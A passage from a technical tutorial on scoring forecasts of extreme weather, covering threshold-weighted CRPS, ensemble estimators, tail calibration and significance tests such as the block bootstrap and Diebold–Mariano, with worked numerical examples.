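Adding up the columns gives about 1.44 and 0.58. The exact integrals are 1.45 °C and 0.60 °C.

The ordinary CRPS is also 1.45 °C on the day that reaches 43 °C, because nearly all of the error is above the record. On the day that reaches 38 °C, it is 2.44 °C, mostly from thresholds between 38 and 40 °C, which the weighted score leaves out.

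An evaluator can compute the same score without integration by clipping the forecast and the observation, which means raising every value below the threshold to the threshold, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. In the example, 16 percent of the forecast probability moves up to 40 °C, and an observation of 38 °C becomes 40 °C. At any lower threshold, the clipped forecast gives a 100 percent chance of exceeding it and the clipped observation does exceed it, so the Brier score is zero. Above 40 °C, the Brier scores do not change. For low extremes, the evaluator lowers every value above the threshold instead.

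The score penalises both false alarms and misses. The forecast of 41 °C scores 0.60 °C if no record occurs, because it gave a record an 84 percent chance. A forecast with a mean of 38 °C and the same spread would score almost zero on that day, but 2.98 °C if the temperature reached 43 °C.

Exaggeration therefore does not pay, provided that the evaluator keeps every day. Take the earlier example with a mean of 33 °C, a standard deviation of 2 °C and a threshold of 36 °C, where a forecaster scored only on the hot days does best by pretending that 36 °C is certain to be passed. Here are the expected threshold-weighted scores for the honest forecast and for that strategy:

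| Forecast | All days | Only days above 36 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.06 °C | 0.82 °C |
| Certain to pass 36 °C | 0.47 °C | 0.41 °C |

The exaggerated forecast scores about eight times worse over all days but twice as well on the hot days. Averaging the threshold-weighted CRPS over a tail subset would bring back the bias the score was designed to avoid.

Truncating a forecast, unlike clipping it, discards the part below the threshold and rescales the rest to 100 percent. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted CRPS with an outcome-weighted CRPS that truncates the forecast. The outcome-weighted version is also proper, but it is zero on every day below the threshold and depends only on the shape of the forecast above it. A forecaster who gives a record a 1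 percent chance can therefore get the same score as one who gives it a 90 percent chance. Unlike the threshold-weighted CRPS, the outcome-weighted version also jumps at the threshold, so a tiny change in a thermometer reading can change the score a lot.

The threshold-weighted CRPS cannot distinguish between two forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so evaluations should also report the ordinary CRPS. For any forecast, the threshold-weighted score also falls as the threshold rises, so a lower score at 40 °C than at 35 °C does not mean that the forecasts are better at 40 °C. Comparisons between forecasters at the same threshold are still valid.

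In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score above the 95 percent quantile was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. This order is correct, but the unconditional forecaster scored within about 5 percent of the perfect one despite having no daily information. A weight that rises gradually around the same threshold gave scores of 0.053, 0.062 and 0.673, which separates the first two more clearly because it includes more moderate values. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting does not generally give a test more power to detect a difference between forecasters.

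### Estimating the score from an ensemble

For an ensemble, the evaluator replaces the expectations in the CRPS formula with averages over the M members x₁ to x_M:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The threshold-weighted version uses the clipped values. Suppose the threshold is 35 °C, four members forecast 33, 34, 36 and 39 °C, and the observation is 37 °C. Clipping changes the members to 35, 35, 36 and 39 °C. Their average distance from the observation is 1.75 °C. The differences between the six pairs of members add up to 13 °C, and each pair appears twice in the double sum, so the second term is 2 × 13 / 32 = 0.81 °C. The score is 1.75 − 0.81 = 0.94 °C. If the observation had been 32 °C, it would have been clipped to 35 °C and the score would have been 0.44 °C.

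This estimate is too high on average for a small ensemble, because a few random draws represent the underlying distribution imperfectly. For an ideal ensemble of M independent members, the expected score is 1 + 1/M times that of an infinite ensemble. That is 2 percent too high with 50 members, 10 percent with ten, and 25 percent with four. The same factor applies after clipping. A 64-member ensemble would therefore score about 1.5 percent better than a 32-member one even if the two systems were equally good.

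The usual correction, often called the fair CRPS, replaces 2M² with 2M(M − 1). In the four-member example, this raises the second term to 1.08 °C and lowers the score to 0.67 °C. For the Brier score, the correction subtracts p(1 − p)/(M − 1), where p is the share of members beyond the threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues use the fair versions because their ensembles have between 32 and 64 members. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) also uses a fair threshold-weighted CRPS.

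The correction is valid only if the members behave like independent draws from one distribution. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that when a post-processing method adjusts each member using the ensemble mean, the members become dependent on each other, and the fair score can improve while the forecast gets worse. By Roberts's formulas, a ten-member ensemble that is already reliable, with equal variance in its predictable and unpredictable parts, gets its best fair score when the members' deviations from their mean are stretched by about 23 percent, which makes the ensemble too spread out. With the plain score, the best stretch is almost exactly zero.

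Two AI weather forecasting papers use the plain score. *GenCast* (2023) notes that its forecasts reuse a limited set of starting conditions, which the fair estimate would not account for. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) combines separately trained copies of a model, so its members are not independent. It adds that the plain score evaluates the forecast that users would receive. The fair score estimates how good the underlying system would be with unlimited members. An evaluator should decide which of these two qualities to measure and apply the same estimator to every system, ideally with the same number of members.

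### The censored likelihood score

If a forecaster issues a smooth probability density f, the evaluator can use a logarithmic score. The censored likelihood score is −log f(y) if the observation y passes the threshold t and −log F(t) if it does not, so below the threshold it depends only on the forecast probability of staying there. In the example with a mean of 41 °C and a record of 40 °C, the score is 2.92 if 43 °C occurs and 1.84 if 38 °C occurs. The censored likelihood score is proper and accounts for both missed events and false alarms. A related score, the conditional likelihood, divides the density by the forecast probability of passing the threshold and gives zero when the threshold is not passed, so it measures severity alone. Logarithmic scores penalize overconfidence much more severely than the CRPS does, and the penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave the observed value no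 probability. They also need a density, which an ensemble does not have until someone fits a curve to its members, so the threshold-weighted CRPS is more practical for raw ensembles.

### Turning point forecasts into distributions

Many systems issue only point forecasts. Some of these are means and others are single model runs, so no single error measure suits them all. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes converting every system's point forecasts into distributions in the same way and then computing the CRPS of those distributions, a score called the potential CRPS.

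The conversion uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast should not mean a lower chance of a high outcome. Here is how it works for one threshold, 35 °C, and five days:

| Forecast | Observed | Above 35 °C? | Fitted chance of passing 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 29 °C | No | 0 percent |
| 31 °C | 32 °C | No | 0 percent |
| 33 °C | 36 °C | Yes | 50 percent |
| 34 °C | 33 °C | No | 50 percent |
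| 36 °C | 38 °C | Yes | 100 percent |

The forecast of 33 °C preceded a hot day, but the higher forecast of 34 °C did not. This breaks the rule, so the method pools the two days and gives both the average probability, 50 percent. Repeating this at every threshold produces a full distribution for each day. No other set of distributions that respects the rule has a lower average CRPS on these data. The same distributions are also optimal for the threshold-weighted CRPS, and Biegert and colleagues use this to obtain a potential score for extremes. When the threshold changes from case to case, as with monthly records, they fit the regression to the departures from the threshold.

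The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated cases in which an unobserved weather state determined the distribution of the outcome. Four forecasters all knew the state but reported different numbers:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Quantile score (90 percent) | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
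| Mean of the outcomes | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcomes | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90 percent quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each conventional measure favours the forecaster who happened to report the matching summary. The potential CRPS is the same for all four forecasters because they share the same information.

Because of the same property, the potential CRPS ignores errors that matter to anyone using the raw forecast. Adding 2.5 to every forecast leaves the score unchanged, so Lerch and colleagues' extremist would score the same as the perfect forecaster. Someone who knows the forecast history could correct for this error, but a member of the public reading "38 °C" could not.

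The method does not allow a fair comparison between a single model run and a mean either. A run contains random detail that a mean averages out, so it ranks days less accurately. For a perfect model with normally distributed weather, the CRPS after conversion is higher for a single run than for the mean by a factor of √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the predictable share of the variance. The run's CRPS is 15 percent higher if a third of the variance is predictable and 40 percent higher if 95 percent is, which is close to its 41 percent disadvantage under RMSE. The mean is more informative, but the gap doesn't show that the model behind the run is worse.

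The potential CRPS also fits the distributions to the same outcomes it then scores them against. If five forecasts put five days in the right order, the score is a perfect zero, even if every forecast was 10 °C off. This matters most for extremes. If only one day in the test passed the threshold and it had the highest forecast, the weighted potential score is zero, which could easily be luck.

Biegert and colleagues show that the in-sample score is the lowest, and therefore best, score the method could get on the same cases, whatever data its distributions were fitted to. They also fitted two of their models on 2018 and 2019 and tested them on 2020. The ranking was largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between the in-sample and out-of-sample scores generally widened as the thresholds became more extreme.

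For record-breaking events, the approach fails entirely on new data. Isotonic regression assigns probability only to values in the data used for fitting, so if the record already takes those data into account, a new record gets zero probability. Every model then gets the same score, which is the amount by which the record was broken, or zero if it wasn't. A low potential score on records therefore shows that a model's forecasts were highest on the days when records were broken, but not that this method could have turned them into good record forecasts.

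Gneiting and colleagues call the potential CRPS slightly optimistic but note that real forecasting services use better correction methods than isotonic regression. They hoped the two effects would balance, and for HRES the potential CRPS was very close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble.

Loveday and Hertneky build a distribution another way, by treating the forecasts at neighbouring grid points as members of an ensemble. This allows for rain that falls slightly away from where the model predicted it. The method requires no fitting to the outcomes, but the evaluator must choose the size of the neighbourhood.

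### Where an improvement comes from

An average score combines days with an extreme and days without one. To see which days are responsible for an improvement, the evaluator can split the average using the outcome o, which is 1 for an exceedance:

mean score = (1/n) Σ Sᵢoᵢ + (1/n) Σ Sᵢ(1 − oᵢ)

The sum over cases that pass the threshold and the sum over the remaining cases are both divided by all n cases, so the two parts add up to the full score. Suppose two ensemble systems forecast 1,000 days, of which 50 pass the threshold. On those 50 days, each system's threshold-weighted scores total 30 °C. On the other 950 days, they total 20 °C for the first system and 30 °C for the second. The first system's average score is 17 percent better (0.050 °C against 0.060 °C), and the whole difference comes from the 950 days that do not pass the threshold.

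This happens with real forecasts too. For one AI system in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, about 99 percent of the improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from cases without a record. Such an improvement is still useful because it means fewer false alarms. But a hospital planner who reads that a system is "17 percent better on extreme heat" would probably expect better forecasts of the heatwaves themselves.

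A forecaster can improve the part from exceedances by exaggerating, so that part is not a fair basis for ranking systems. In the example with a threshold of 36 °C, always forecasting an exceedance would halve the exceedance part, from 0.055 to 0.027 °C, but raise the other part from 0.002 to 0.439 °C. The evaluator should rank systems on the total and use the parts to explain it.

### Forecast and observed frequency

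A system can have the better score and still forecast extremes much too often or too rarely. The simplest check is to add up the forecast probabilities of passing the threshold and divide by the number of cases that did pass it. If the probabilities add up to 80 over 1,000 days but only 50 days passed the threshold, the ratio is 1.6, so the system forecast extremes too often. At the most extreme heat threshold that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, all four AI systems scored better than the physics-based ensemble, although two forecast such heat more than twice as often as it occurred and the other two about a third less often. Only 28 cases passed that threshold, and many probably came from the same heatwaves.

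The ratio of expected to observed exceedances varies by chance even when the forecast probabilities are right. If the days are also independent, the standard deviation of the number of exceedances is the square root of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a constant 5 percent forecast over 1,000 days, this is about 7 days, compared with an expected count of 50, so ratios from 0.8 to 1.4 would not be surprising. The range is narrower for sharper forecasts and wider when days are dependent.

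A ratio near 1 does not show that the probabilities are right, because a forecaster who gives too high a chance in cool weather and too low a chance in hot weather can still get the right total. Computing the ratio separately for groups known in advance, such as seasons or levels of forecast probability, can reveal these errors.

### Tail calibration

The frequency ratio also leaves out how large the exceedances are. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration to cover both. Their definition concerns what happens as the threshold approaches the highest possible value. In practice, an evaluator has to check it at one or more finite thresholds, and Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it that way. A forecaster is tail calibrated at threshold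 t if:

- exceedances occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply on average
- when an exceedance occurs, its size is consistent with the forecast distribution above t

To check the sizes, the evaluator computes this value for each exceedance y:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The value z is the forecast probability, given that the threshold was passed, that the exceedance would be no larger than the one that occurred. In the example with a mean of 41 °C and a record of 40 °C, an observation of 41 °C gives z = 0.41 and an observation of 43 °C gives z = 0.97. If the forecast distributions are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values close to 1 mean that the exceedances are larger than forecast and the forecast tail is too light, while too many close to 0 mean that the tail is too heavy.

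This check uses only days selected by their outcome, which is what caused the forecaster's dilemma. It is still sound because it applies the same selection to the forecast, comparing the observed temperatures above 40 °C with the part of the forecast above 40 °C. Using F(y) alone on the same days would make even an ideal forecaster's forecasts look too low.

Allen, Koh and colleagues combine the two conditions in one plot. For each u between 0 and 1, they divide the number of exceedances with z ≤ u by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold. For a tail-calibrated forecaster, the result should be close to u, so the plot should lie near the diagonal. At u = 1, the result is the observed frequency divided by the forecast frequency. This is the inverse of Van Velthoven and colleagues' ratio, so readers need to check which version a paper reports.

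Neither condition is enough on its own. A forecaster who gives every extreme half its true probability gets the sizes right but the frequency wrong. Allen, Koh and colleagues also describe a forecaster whose probabilities are correct on average over all days but vary from day to day independently of the weather. This forecaster gets the frequency of exceedances right, but usually predicts much smaller values on the days when very large ones occur, so the values of z pile up near 1.

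Allen, Koh and colleagues applied the checks to one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018, about 81,500 cases in all. The raw 51-member ECMWF ensemble had too little spread and forecast too much rain. A standard statistical correction made the forecasts look well calibrated overall. But at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the top 3, 1 and 0.5 percent of amounts, the tails of the corrected forecasts were clearly too light, and increasingly so at higher thresholds. Tests at 10 and 15 mm rejected tail calibration with p-values of practically zero. Those tests assumed independent cases, but one storm can cross many stations on the same day, so the p-values are too small. The steady change with the threshold in the plots is more convincing. The researchers attribute the light tails to the type of distribution that the correction assumed.

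Training a model on a weighted score does not guarantee calibrated tails either. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues tested three types of model on UK wind speeds, from a simple formula to a neural network that generates samples. None produced calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for poor tail calibration during training improved the forecasts of extremes but made the forecasts worse overall.

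Tail calibration checks assess each forecaster separately and do not rank them. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day is calibrated in the tail but gives no warning of when an extreme is more likely. Evaluators therefore need the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare forecasters and the calibration checks to decide whether users can trust the stated probabilities.

### What no proper score can detect

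A proper score may fail to reveal a badly wrong tail, even with unlimited data. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that for any proper score and any true distribution, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the truth, as long as a distribution with a heavier tail exists. Taillardat and colleagues had earlier shown this for the weighted CRPS.

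The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution H into the true distribution G. However small λ is, far enough out the mixture's tail depends almost entirely on H. But as λ shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible one. For the CRPS, the exact difference is:

λ² ∫ (H(z) − G(z))² dz

Suppose tomorrow's maximum follows a normal distribution with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecaster issues this distribution but gives 0.1% of the weight to a second normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 °C. The true chance of exceeding 45 °C is about one in a billion, but the forecast gives about one in 8,700. The expected CRPS rises from 1.13 °C by only roughly one millionth of a degree. Scoring only the thresholds above 36 or 40 °C does not solve the problem, because for any threshold fixed in advance, a small enough weight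 on the second distribution makes the difference in score negligible.

Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that expected scores are unsuitable for comparing forecasts of quantities such as the tail index. They add that users often need the tail index only to estimate something else, such as a high quantile, for which scores do exist. An evaluator cannot score the mean of the worst few percent of outcomes on its own, but can score it together with the quantile where the worst few percent begin, so forecasters who report both numbers can be compared fairly.

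In response, Allen, Koh and colleagues proved that using several proper scores together does not overcome the limits of a single score. They propose tail calibration instead because it examines the tail directly. It can reveal faults that averaging hides in a score, as it did with European rainfall data.

It still needs observations in the part of the tail where the forecast is wrong. In the example above, the forecaster expects about one day in 8,700 to pass 45 °C, but almost none do. An evaluator would need about 26,000 days (71 years) without such a day for the absence to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Allen, Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold must be high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave sufficient data.

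## Putting an interval on the difference between two forecasters

The gap between two models needs its own standard error because both models forecast the same days. The evaluator calculates it from the difference between the two models' scores on each case.

### One difference for each case

Suppose that models A and B both tend to forecast too low on five hot days:

| Day | A's error | B's error | A's squared error | B's squared error | Difference |
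|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 °C | −2 °C | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 °C | −4 °C | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | −1 °C | −1 °C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 °C | −3 °C | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| 5 | −4 °C | −3 °C | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | | | 11.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

The standard error of A's average is 4.3 °C² and that of B's is 2.6 °C². If the models had forecast different days, the standard error of the gap would be √(4.3² + 2.6²) = 5.0 °C². Calculated from the last column, it is only 2.5 °C², because day 2 was hard for both models and most of the increase it causes in both averages cancels in the subtraction. Analyzing the last column is called a paired comparison.

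Separate intervals for each model leave out this cancelling, so an overlap between them doesn't show whether the models differ. Suppose that in a second town A has an RMSE of 3.0 °C on 50 hot days and B has 2.7 °C. With independent days and normal errors, the 95 percent intervals are about 2.4 to 3.6 °C and 2.2 to 3.2 °C. They overlap heavily, and they would be the same whether the two models made nearly identical errors or completely unrelated ones. Even for unrelated errors, requiring the intervals to separate is too strict. Two equally wide intervals separate only when the gap between the RMSEs is 3.9 times the standard error of one model's RMSE, but a gap of 2.8 times is significant at the 5 percent level.

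### The second town, step by step

The MSE is 9.00 °C² for A and 7.29 °C² for B, so the difference is 1.71 °C². If both sets of errors are normal with a mean of zero and have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily score difference is:

Var(d) = 2σ_A⁴ + 2σ_B⁴ − 4ρ²σ_A²σ_B²

The last term is the cancelling. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 162.0 + 106.3 − 212.6 = 55.7, and the standard error of the average difference is √(55.7 / 50) = 1.06 °C². Here is the result for three correlations:

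| Correlation between the models' errors | Standard error (°C²) | 95 percent interval (°C²) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | −2.8 to 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | −0.4 to 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 3.6 |

A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The differences in the first two rows are smaller than that, and the correlation would have to be about 0.94 for 50 days to be enough. The evaluator does not need to guess the correlation, because the standard deviation of the daily differences already includes its effect.

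Real tail errors are less regular than this. If both models' errors had a kurtosis of 10 and their squared errors were as correlated as in the second row, the standard error would be 2.2 °C² instead of 1.06. The errors may also be biased, as in the first town. There, A's RMSE was 2.0 °C and B's was 2.3 °C, an MSE difference of 1.29 °C² in A's favour. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the averages assumed earlier (−0.2 °C for A and −1.2 °C for B), the standard error of that difference is 0.74 °C², so A's lead is not significant either, even if all 50 days are independent.

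### Effective sample size

The days are usually not independent. If a model underestimates the strength of a heatwave on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent cases at hand. For n cases in clusters of m, with a correlation of r between score differences in the same cluster:

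effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the 50 hot days consist of ten five-day heatwaves and r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 50 / 3, or about 17. The standard error in the second town then rises from 1.06 to 1.83 °C².

For a score averaged over every day, the evaluator can use the correlations between days that are k days apart. The variance of the average grows by this factor:

V = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r_k

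If the correlation is 0.5 after one day, 0.25 after two and so on, V is about 3, and 1,000 days carry as much information as 333 independent days. Gilleland (2023), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing In Atmospheric Science Applications*, notes that this correction works well for autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the few before it. Users often simplify further by estimating only the correlation after one day.

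The interval has to account for correlation between days in the score differences, not in the temperatures themselves. Temperatures on neighbouring days may be strongly correlated even when the score differences between two good models are nearly uncorrelated.

Dependence in space can be far larger. Ten heatwaves that each cover 300 grid cells for four days supply 12,000 cases. If the cases within each heatwave were perfectly correlated, the effective sample size would be ten, and a standard error that treats every case as independent would be about 35 times too small. The actual effective sample size is between ten and 12,000, but it is usually safer to count each heatwave as one event.

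### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap avoids having to model the correlations. Resampling single days would break up the heatwaves and make the interval too narrow, so the evaluator resamples whole blocks:

1. List the cases in order of time, with the observation and both models' forecasts or scores for each case.
2. Divide the test period into blocks, such as ten-day stretches or whole summers.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the resample has as many blocks as the original. Keep everything in a block together, including all its locations and both models.
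4. Compute both models' scores on the resample and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the differences. The 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles are the ends of an approximate 95 percent interval.

Suppose the 50 hot days in the second town come from five summers:

| Summer | Hot days | A's total squared error | B's total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
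| 2 | 18 | 210 | 140 |
| 3 | 9 | 70 | 72 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 110 | 90 |
| All | 50 | 450 | 364.5 |

One resample might contain summers 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Over its 41 hot days, the RMSE is 2.75 °C for A and 2.69 °C for B, a difference of 0.06 °C. Another might contain summer 2 three times, with summers 4 and 5, which gives 73 hot days and a difference of 0.53 °C. A has the lower RMSE in about 7 percent of all possible resamples, so the 95 percent interval includes zero. This happens because summer 2 accounts for 70 of the 85.5 °C² by which A's total squared error exceeds B's in the table, and about a third of the resamples leave that summer out.

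Pairing is essential in step 3 because drawing summers separately for A and B could give A the hard summer and B the easy ones. The interval would then include variation unrelated to the models.

### Choices that change the interval

A block should be longer than the time over which score differences depend on each other. Short blocks split heatwaves and give intervals that are too narrow, while long blocks leave too few to resample. Trying several lengths is a practical check. If the interval keeps widening as the blocks get longer, the shorter ones were missing some dependence. Wessel and colleagues used five-day blocks and 2,000 resamples for global temperature forecasts, and reached the same conclusions with blocks of one and ten days.

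If blocks can start on any day, the first and last days of the record appear in fewer blocks than the others. The circular version solves this by joining the end of the record to its beginning. In Gilleland's example, which uses seven values and blocks of three, the sixth block consists of the last two values and the first one, and the seventh consists of the last value and the first two.

Blocks should match how the extremes cluster in time. Ten-day blocks are reasonable for a few years of temperature data. For heavy rain, each storm is a natural block, and the quiet periods between storms need to be blocks too if the score covers every day. Whole seasons or years are best when conditions such as drought persist for months, but they require a long record. The data of Wessel and colleagues cover only 2022, so their intervals show how much the scores vary between parts of that year, but not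 how the models would compare in a year with different heatwaves, whatever the block length.

The simplest approach is to average each model's score over all grid cells for each day, weighted by area, and then take the daily difference between the models. Wessel and colleagues did this for 351,848 land cells, which reduces about 128 million cases a year to at most 365 differences. The daily averages already include spatial correlation, so it needs no separate treatment. Testing each cell separately would mean hundreds of thousands of tests, some of them significant by chance.

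If the evaluator set the threshold in advance, it should stay the same in every bootstrap resample, and the number of exceedances will vary. If the tail subset is defined as the 50 hottest days of the test period, the evaluator should select the 50 hottest days again in each resample, as when bootstrapping a single RMSE.

By chance, some resamples contain few exceedances or none. If k of many blocks contain an exceedance, the share of resamples with none is about e⁻ᵏ, which is 37 percent for one block, 5 percent for three and 0.7 percent for five. Tail-subset RMSE is undefined in resamples with no exceedances, and if the evaluator discards them, the interval describes only periods in which extremes occurred. With three such blocks, the RMSE is undefined in 5 percent of resamples, more than the 2.5 percent that lie beyond each end of a 95 percent interval, so no such interval is meaningful.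 A threshold-weighted score computed on all days is always defined, but in resamples without exceedances it depends only on false alarms.

*Testing the tests* (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018) simulated pairs of forecasts with errors correlated over time and between the two models. Bootstraps that allow for dependence over time handled both kinds of correlation well but needed large samples to be accurate. The most robust method was the Hering–Genton test, a version of the Diebold–Mariano test that fits a smooth curve to the correlations between days.

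### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test uses a formula instead of resampling. Let d be the score difference on each of T days, d̄ its average and γ_k the covariance between differences k days apart. The statistic is:

DM = d̄ / √(ω² / T), where ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{h−1})

Here h is the forecast lead time in days. Three-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday both miss any weather surprise on Wednesday and Thursday, so their errors are correlated. If the forecasts make the best use of the information available, errors from forecasts at least h days apart are uncorrelated, so the sum stops at h − 1. If the models are equally good on average and T is large, DM follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

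The two ensemble systems had average threshold-weighted scores of 0.050 and 0.060 °C over 1,000 days. Assume the daily difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.12 °C. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 0.0038 °C and the gap of 0.010 °C would be 2.6 standard errors. For three-day forecasts whose daily differences have correlations of 0.5 after one day and 0.25 after two, ω² is 2.5 times γ₀. The standard error rises to 0.006 °C, and the gap is 1.7 standard errors.

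Real forecasts are not perfectly efficient, and weather patterns persist, so many evaluators include more lags in the sum and give longer lags less weight. The Bartlett weight on γ_k is 1 − k/(L + 1), where L is the last lag included. Wessel and colleagues set L to h − 1 plus four days to allow for persistent weather.

For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by this factor:

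√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

They also recommended comparing the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for significance. With 1,000 days and h = 3, the factor is 0.997, which makes no practical difference. With 20 cases and h = 5, the factor is 0.77, and the threshold at the 5% level rises from 1.96 to 2.09.

The correction cannot help when the estimate of ω² is negative, which can happen because the sum includes covariances estimated from little data. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20 percent of the time with 16 cases and over 40 percent with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, so the test always finds a difference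 between the models when this happens. In the simulations, this made a test meant to be wrong 10 percent of the time wrong almost half the time in the worst case. Using Bartlett weights throughout prevents negative estimates, but the worst error rate was about as high.

Coroneo and Iacone's method did much better. It estimates ω² from the slowest fluctuations in the score differences and requires a larger statistic for significance. With 16 or more cases, its error rate stayed below 12 percent. For forecasts one step ahead, however, the simpler 1997 correction is the better choice because its error rates were accurate and it detected real differences more often.

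The verdict can depend on which version the evaluator picks. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compared professional forecasters' estimates of US economic growth in the current quarter with a simple no-change forecast, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016:

| Version of the test | Statistic | Value needed at the 5 percent level | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
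| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, few lags | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, more lags, stricter limit | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine-based variance | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Coroneo and Iacone | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| t-test on five block averages | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The third and fourth versions use almost the same statistic and differ mainly in how large it must be to count as significant. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the stricter versions when the results disagree, because the others reject the null hypothesis too often in small samples.

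The last version, by Ibragimov and Müller, is the simplest. The evaluator divides the period into a few equal blocks, averages the score differences in each one and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. This requires no estimate of ω². For the five summers in the second town, the totals of A's squared error minus B's are −4, 70, −2, 1.5 and 20. Their mean is 17.1 with a standard error of 13.9, so the statistic is 1.2, below the 2.78 needed for significance with five blocks. With so few blocks, only a large and steady difference can be significant.

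All these versions assume that the average score difference is stable over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that if it changes, the standard test can miss real differences because it treats the change as noise. This could easily happen if one model is better in summer and the other in winter.

### Too few exceedances

Even a large number of independent days may not be enough for a reliable interval when the score emphasises extremes. Suppose A always gives 36 °C as its 99 percent quantile and B always gives 37 °C. A's quantile score is better by 0.01 on days at or below 36 °C and worse by 0.99 on days above 37 °C. If 1 percent of days are above 37 °C and the rest are below 36 °C, the two forecasts have the same average score.

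In a test of 100 independent days, there is a 37 percent chance that no day passes 37 °C. Forecaster A is then better by exactly 0.01 every day, so the estimated variance is zero and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite. The same problem affects the threshold-weighted CRPS. On a day that stays below the threshold, the score depends only on the forecast, and the forecaster who gave extremes less probability scores better. When exceedances are scarce, that forecaster therefore tends to look better, and the test overstates the certainty of the difference.

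In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) measured this effect with 99 percent prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome 99 percent of the time. One simulation compared a narrow and a wide interval with the same expected score over 250 cases. The test wrongly favoured the narrow interval 12.0 percent of the time with normal errors and 18.6 percent with heavy-tailed errors, when it should have done so 2.5 percent of the time. Across all the simulations, it never wrongly favoured the wide interval more than 2.8 percent of the time. It wrongly favoured the narrow interval more than 5 percent of the time whenever fewer than 25 outcomes were expected to fall outside that interval, and in some heavy-tailed cases when as many as 63 were.

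The 1997 correction changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because the problem is skewness. Most days favour the narrow interval slightly, and a few favour the wide one by a lot. A bootstrap-t handles this better. For each resample, the evaluator subtracts the original difference from the resampled one and divides the result by the resample's own standard error. The quantiles of these values then replace ±1.96. This kept the error rate at or below 3.6 percent except in the smallest heavy-tailed test, which had about four expected misses, where it was 6.4 percent.

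Coelho also compared forecasts of the worst 2.5 percent of daily returns on seven stock indices, in windows of 250 days. When the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the remaining days contradicted the result 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent when it favoured the more cautious one. With a bootstrap-t using ten-day blocks, the rates were 12.9 and 9.5 percent. Because the windows of different indices overlap in time, Coelho resampled whole calendar years to get an interval for the gap between 18.4 and 6.9 percent. The interval ran from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that the first rate is higher, but not by how much.

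### Errors with very heavy tails

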